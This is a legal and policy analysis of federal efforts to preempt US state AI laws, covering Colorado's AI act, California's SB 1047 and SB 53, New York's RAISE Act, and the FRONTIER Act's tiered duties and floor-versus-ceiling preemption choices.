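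The funding conditions revive the approach of Ted Cruz's version of the moratorium, but without a vote in Congress, which is a serious legal weakness. Congress may attach conditions to federal money, but the Supreme Court requires it to state them clearly so that states know what they are accepting. Congress said nothing about AI regulation when it created the broadband program in 2021. Even a state that expects to win in court, though, may not want to wait years for its money.

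The FTC proposed its policy statement in July 2026. Its theory is based on the federal ban on deceptive practices. Suppose a state law forces a developer to change an AI model's accurate answer to avoid unequal results between racial groups. Under the FTC's theory, the altered answer is false, and a company that supplies it deceives its customers. The company therefore can't obey both laws, and the federal ban preempts the state law.

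This theory is better than the FCC's because the FTC has authority over deceptive claims about AI, which avoids the problem that defeated the FCC in *Mozilla*. But it only works against a state law that requires false outputs, and such laws are hard to find. A duty to check hiring software for bias does not require anyone to lie. Many of the software's outputs also aren't true or false in the relevant sense. A score that ranks job applicants is a prediction or a recommendation, and a company can change how it calculates the score and tell customers it has done so.

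The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, is among the critics of the FTC's approach. Two general features of the law favor the critics. First, the FTC Act has no clause that expressly preempts state consumer protection law, and states have enforced their own bans on deceptive practices alongside it for decades. Second, a policy statement explains how an agency reads a statute but does not bind the public as a regulation would. Justice Thomas's doubts about preemption by agency policy apply directly to such a statement. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to the FTC's reading of the statute. No court is known to have ruled on the FTC's theory, and the policy statement is hard to challenge while it is still a proposal.

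The administration has also asked Congress for the power it lacks. The order called for a legislative recommendation, and the White House published a four-page framework on March 20, 2026. According to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, the framework urged Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" while leaving states free to enforce laws against fraud, protect children and consumers, and control zoning. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) described it as a list of priorities rather than a concrete legislative plan, and predicted that Congress would have great difficulty passing anything like it, even under Republican control.

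The framework leaves the hardest choice, which state laws to override, to whoever drafts the bill. "Undue" could cover almost any AI law or almost none, and the exception for consumer protection could exempt many of the laws that the main rule would override. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, is titled "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence".

### Colorado

That act was the broadest state AI law of its time and the only one the executive order criticized by name. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to give deployers information about a system's risks and limits. Most deployers had to run a risk-management program, assess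 each system's impact every year and tell people when one was involved in a decision about them. Someone who received an unfavorable decision could get an explanation, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. Only the state attorney general could enforce the act.

The FTC theory is, in brief, the executive order's claim that the act might force AI models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The act's text gives this claim limited support, because a duty of reasonable care mostly requires companies to look for problems and manage them. The government's best argument is that a cautious company might adjust accurate predictions to avoid a lawsuit. A court would have needed evidence about particular systems to decide whether that was likely.

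Colorado delayed its AI act almost four months before Trump signed the executive order. Governor Jared Polis had signed the act in May 2024 with open reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Technology companies and other businesses objected to its cost, while consumer and labor groups defended its protections. Legislators failed to agree on a rewrite in a special session in August 2025, so they postponed the act to June 30, 2026.

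xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, and the Justice Department then challenged the act in court. In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a new law on automated decisions, before any court had ruled and before the original had taken effect.

Federal pressure under the executive order probably contributed to Colorado's rewrite, since a federal lawsuit makes a state law harder to keep and gives its opponents in the state a new argument. But the governor's doubts, the business lobbying and the June deadline all predated the suit and might have led to a rewrite without it, so we can't tell from Colorado's experience how much the federal pressure mattered.

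The pressure also did not achieve what preemption would have. No court held that federal law overrides a state ban on algorithmic discrimination, so Colorado could restore its original act or another state could pass it, and companies would have to comply unless they won a case of their own. Pressure also affects states unevenly, because those that badly need federal broadband money have more reason to give in. It is therefore a poor substitute for a statute for companies that want one national rule, though the prospect of a federal lawsuit may be enough to discourage a state legislator from sponsoring an AI bill.

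## Federal floors and federal ceilings

Only Congress can replace the states' AI laws with one national rule, and in doing so it must choose between a floor, which states may exceed, and a ceiling, which they may not. The Task Force's chapter illustrates the choice with four laws on privacy and electronic commerce, but the label of floor or ceiling fits only the first one well.

### The chapter's four models

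The chapter's example of a federal floor is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its privacy rules override contrary state laws unless the state law is "more stringent", which mostly means that it protects medical records better or gives patients easier access to them. For example, HIPAA gives a hospital 30 days to supply a copy of a patient's record, but California law gives it 15, so a California hospital has 15 days. The chapter is right that HIPAA's privacy rules are a floor, but the statute's standards for electronic billing have no exception for stricter state laws.

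The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN) is the chapter's example of a federal ceiling. Under E-SIGN, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because it is electronic, and states can't require a particular signing technology. But E-SIGN works mostly as a default rule, because a state may replace the main federal rule by adopting a model statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, or by writing an alternative that is consistent with E-SIGN and favors no technology. Every state except New York has adopted the model statute.

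The chapter also treats the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a ceiling, which is doubtful. The GDPR applies directly in every member country, so it sets the minimum as well as the maximum. It also leaves many matters to national law. Each country can set the age at which children may consent to online services using their data, from 13 to 16. Countries can also add conditions on the use of genetic, biometric and health data, so the GDPR is closer to a floor for health data.

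The last example is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect data from children under 13. The chapter uses it to show how Congress can preempt state law and still let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. The chapter is right about enforcement, since a state attorney general can sue under COPPA in federal court after notifying the FTC. The state cannot sue while the FTC is suing the same company over the same violation.

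COPPA's preemption is weaker than the chapter suggests, because it reaches only state liability that is "inconsistent" with the federal rules. In *Jones v. Google*, families sued under state law, accusing Google of tracking children on YouTube. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed, holding that a state law against the same conduct is not inconsistent with COPPA. The FTC told the court that it agreed. A new federal law that copied COPPA's wording would therefore work more like a floor than a ceiling.

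### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, four months before the Task Force's report. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass-casualty weapons or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required yearly outside audits and gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

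Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger, because a small specialized model could be as harmful as a large one. But he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress didn't.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers.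 It doesn't require outside audits or a shutdown capability, and it doesn't prohibit any release.

SB 53 lets developers follow certain federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," California's, so the state decides whether a federal standard is good enough. A developer that chooses to follow a designated rule violates California law if it breaks that rule. SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adopting new rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. AI companies want Congress to place a similar limit on California.

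New York and Illinois followed California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator, and its main reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days for incidents without imminent danger. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which the Washington Examiner described as a measure to make the largest models more transparent and accountable. Three big states had settled on broadly similar laws, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork, at least for frontier safety.

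### One incident under three kinds of federal law

Suppose a developer discovers at noon on Monday that its model has caused an incident that puts lives in immediate danger. California requires a report by noon on Tuesday and New York by noon on Thursday, leaving aside any other deadlines in the two statutes. Now suppose that Congress passes a 48-hour rule, which would put the federal deadline at noon on Wednesday. The result depends on the form of preemption:

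| Form of federal law | California's 24-hour duty | New York's 72-hour duty | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 48 hours | Survives | Survives, but can't excuse a late federal report | Tuesday noon |
| Ceiling of 48 hours | Overridden | Survives, because it asks for less than the federal rule | Wednesday noon |
| Bare moratorium, with no federal rule | Unenforceable | Unenforceable | Never |

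A pure federal ceiling only stops states from requiring more than federal law does, so New York could keep a slower reporting deadline. Congress more often bars states from regulating a subject at all, which would end New York's reporting duty too. The developer would then report once, to the federal government, and officials in New York and California would learn of the danger only if someone passed the report on.

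The three deadlines also don't conflict. A developer that sends everyone a report by Tuesday noon has obeyed every law, so a court would have no reason to find compliance impossible. In this example, a ceiling gives the company an extra day and perhaps less paperwork, which doesn't seem worth delaying a warning about a threat to life. However, the length of the federal deadline matters as much as whether it is a floor or a ceiling. The June draft of the Great American AI Act set a 24-hour deadline for such emergencies, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Lori Trahan's office. At 24 hours, a floor and a ceiling would both leave California's timing unchanged.

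### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the Task Force, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with Trahan on July 23, 2026, along with two more members from each party. The bill developed from their June draft but replaced the draft's three-year freeze on state laws about model development with a narrower clause, for which the sponsors' summary gives no end date. The sponsors still wanted uniformity, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, quotes Trahan promising the largest developers "a single, clear national standard to build on".

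The bill's duties increase with a developer's size, as the section-by-section summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan explains:

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
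| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed outside organization to assess continuously whether safeguards are adequate |

The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months. A developer must pass both tests to leave the lowest tier, so a laboratory that spent billions but earned almost nothing would stay there. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. That is a weakness if training becomes more efficient, because a dangerous model might then need fewer than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend work, initially for 45 days, on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

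Section 9 preempts state law on three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Its savings clause preserves generally applicable laws, rules on how deployers and users employ AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on the AI that states themselves buy and use. This preemption is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Hiring and lending rules like Colorado's would mostly survive, and California's law on training data, which the June draft would have overridden, probably would too.

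The summary's wording has two problems. It says Section 9 forbids "new substantive obligations", which could mean that existing state laws survive, but it also describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Section 9 also protects "AI developers", a broader term than the bill's own "frontier developer". If courts took the broader term literally, a company just below the threshold might escape both the federal duties and any similar state ones. The Task Force's finding that definitions must suit their purpose applies to both problems.

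SB 53 falls largely within the list of closed subjects because it is mostly about transparency and reporting. SB 1047's toughest provisions, the shutdown capability and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, do not fit any of the three subjects. A state could argue that Section 9 lets it enact those provisions while forbidding the milder ones. Developers would reply that such a law is an obstacle to the federal scheme, and they might win, since *Geier* allows implied preemption beyond an express clause. But it would be strange for Congress to leave the most burdensome kind of state law to the courts.

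State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and audit reports, and could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the transparency and verification rules. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office compared the same arrangement in the June draft to COPPA and the Clean Air Act, and said it would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". The comparison is only partly right. COPPA leaves parallel state laws in force, and the Clean Air Act lets states set many stricter pollution limits. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state could enforce the federal rules on the three closed subjects but could not set stricter ones.

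### Objections to the ceiling

Most of the states' recorded opposition concerned the June draft. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Michael Moore's office, reported a letter from legislators in 42 states, organized by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among the legislators, and described fears that the draft could gut Massachusetts' data privacy laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

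The July bill addresses the privacy worry fairly well but not Haworth's, because the three subjects it closes to the states are the ones on which California, New York and Illinois had set their floor. The sponsors had spent seven weeks taking comments on the June draft and narrowing its preemption. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, had also had concerns about the draft, but called the FRONTIER Act the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in another release from Capitol Releases.

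Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill would preempt state safeguards and that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that the bill does create a confidential channel that any employee can use, but omits the June draft's protection against being fired for using it. SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive preemption, since they fall outside the three subjects, but they would help only employees whom California law covers.

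Timing is another weakness. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If preemption began on the day the bill became law, developers could for a time have neither state duties nor fully developed federal ones. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps each state law in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

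The main argument for a federal ceiling is still Adam Thierer's claim that companies can't keep up with fifty legislatures. It is strongest for auditing, where several states could demand separate audits of the same model by different methods. It is weaker for deadlines, because a company can meet the shortest one.

### Floor preemption

Congress could instead make the federal rules a floor and leave more protective state laws in force. That would meet the states' main objection, but someone would have to decide which laws count as more protective.

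A 24-hour deadline is plainly more protective than a 48-hour one, but other state rules are harder to compare with a federal rule. A state might require developers to publish their full security plans, which would inform the public but also help people who want to steal the model. Another might require audits twice a year but let the developer choose a friendly auditor. Whether either law protects people better than the federal rule is a matter of judgment, and the answer could depend on who decides.

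Under HIPAA's privacy rules, stricter state laws apply without federal approval. Hospitals and their lawyers compare the state and federal rules, and courts settle any dispute. This protects state laws from political interference, but companies may wait years to learn which rule applies.

Under the Clean Air Act, California may set stricter car emission standards than the federal government only if the Environmental Protection Agency grants it a waiver. The first Trump administration withdrew one such waiver in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and Congress canceled others in 2025. A similar arrangement for AI would let an administration that sues states over their AI laws also decide whether those laws should remain in force. California's SB 53 does the opposite and lets the state decide, which no company worried about regulation by fifty legislatures would accept as a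 national model.

Courts are probably the best choice to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal floor, provided that Congress gives them a measurable test. A statute could define a more protective law as one with a shorter deadline, a lower threshold or more frequent audits, and require a challenger to prove that the state law fails that test. Some cases would still be hard, but companies could predict most of the results.

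### After the midterms

The FRONTIER Act made little progress before the elections. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action by early September. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had pressed for a committee vote that month. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he also wanted to add language on keeping models contained, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

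Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a tougher Senate bill, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design against catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court, and it would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and they had not published a text.

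These terms are closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. A federal ceiling set at that level would take less protection away from the public than one set at the level of disclosure rules, because few states had passed anything as strict. But it would still stop states from responding if the federal government had the power to block a model and chose not to use it.

The midterms changed who will write the next version. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats are set to control both chambers from January 2027. They expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but think a federal standard could follow. Any bill this Congress has not passed, including H.R. 9925, expires in early January. Obernolte will then be in the minority party, and Thune and Cruz will lose their posts as majority leader and committee chair.

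Trahan will be in the majority, but her bill may not be the one that advances. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own AI framework. A Democratic bill with a floor would need 60 votes in the Senate and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Trump has asked for one federal standard, which a floor would not provide. While Republicans still held Congress, Jung argued that preemption would take a bipartisan compromise, and divided government makes compromise harder to avoid.
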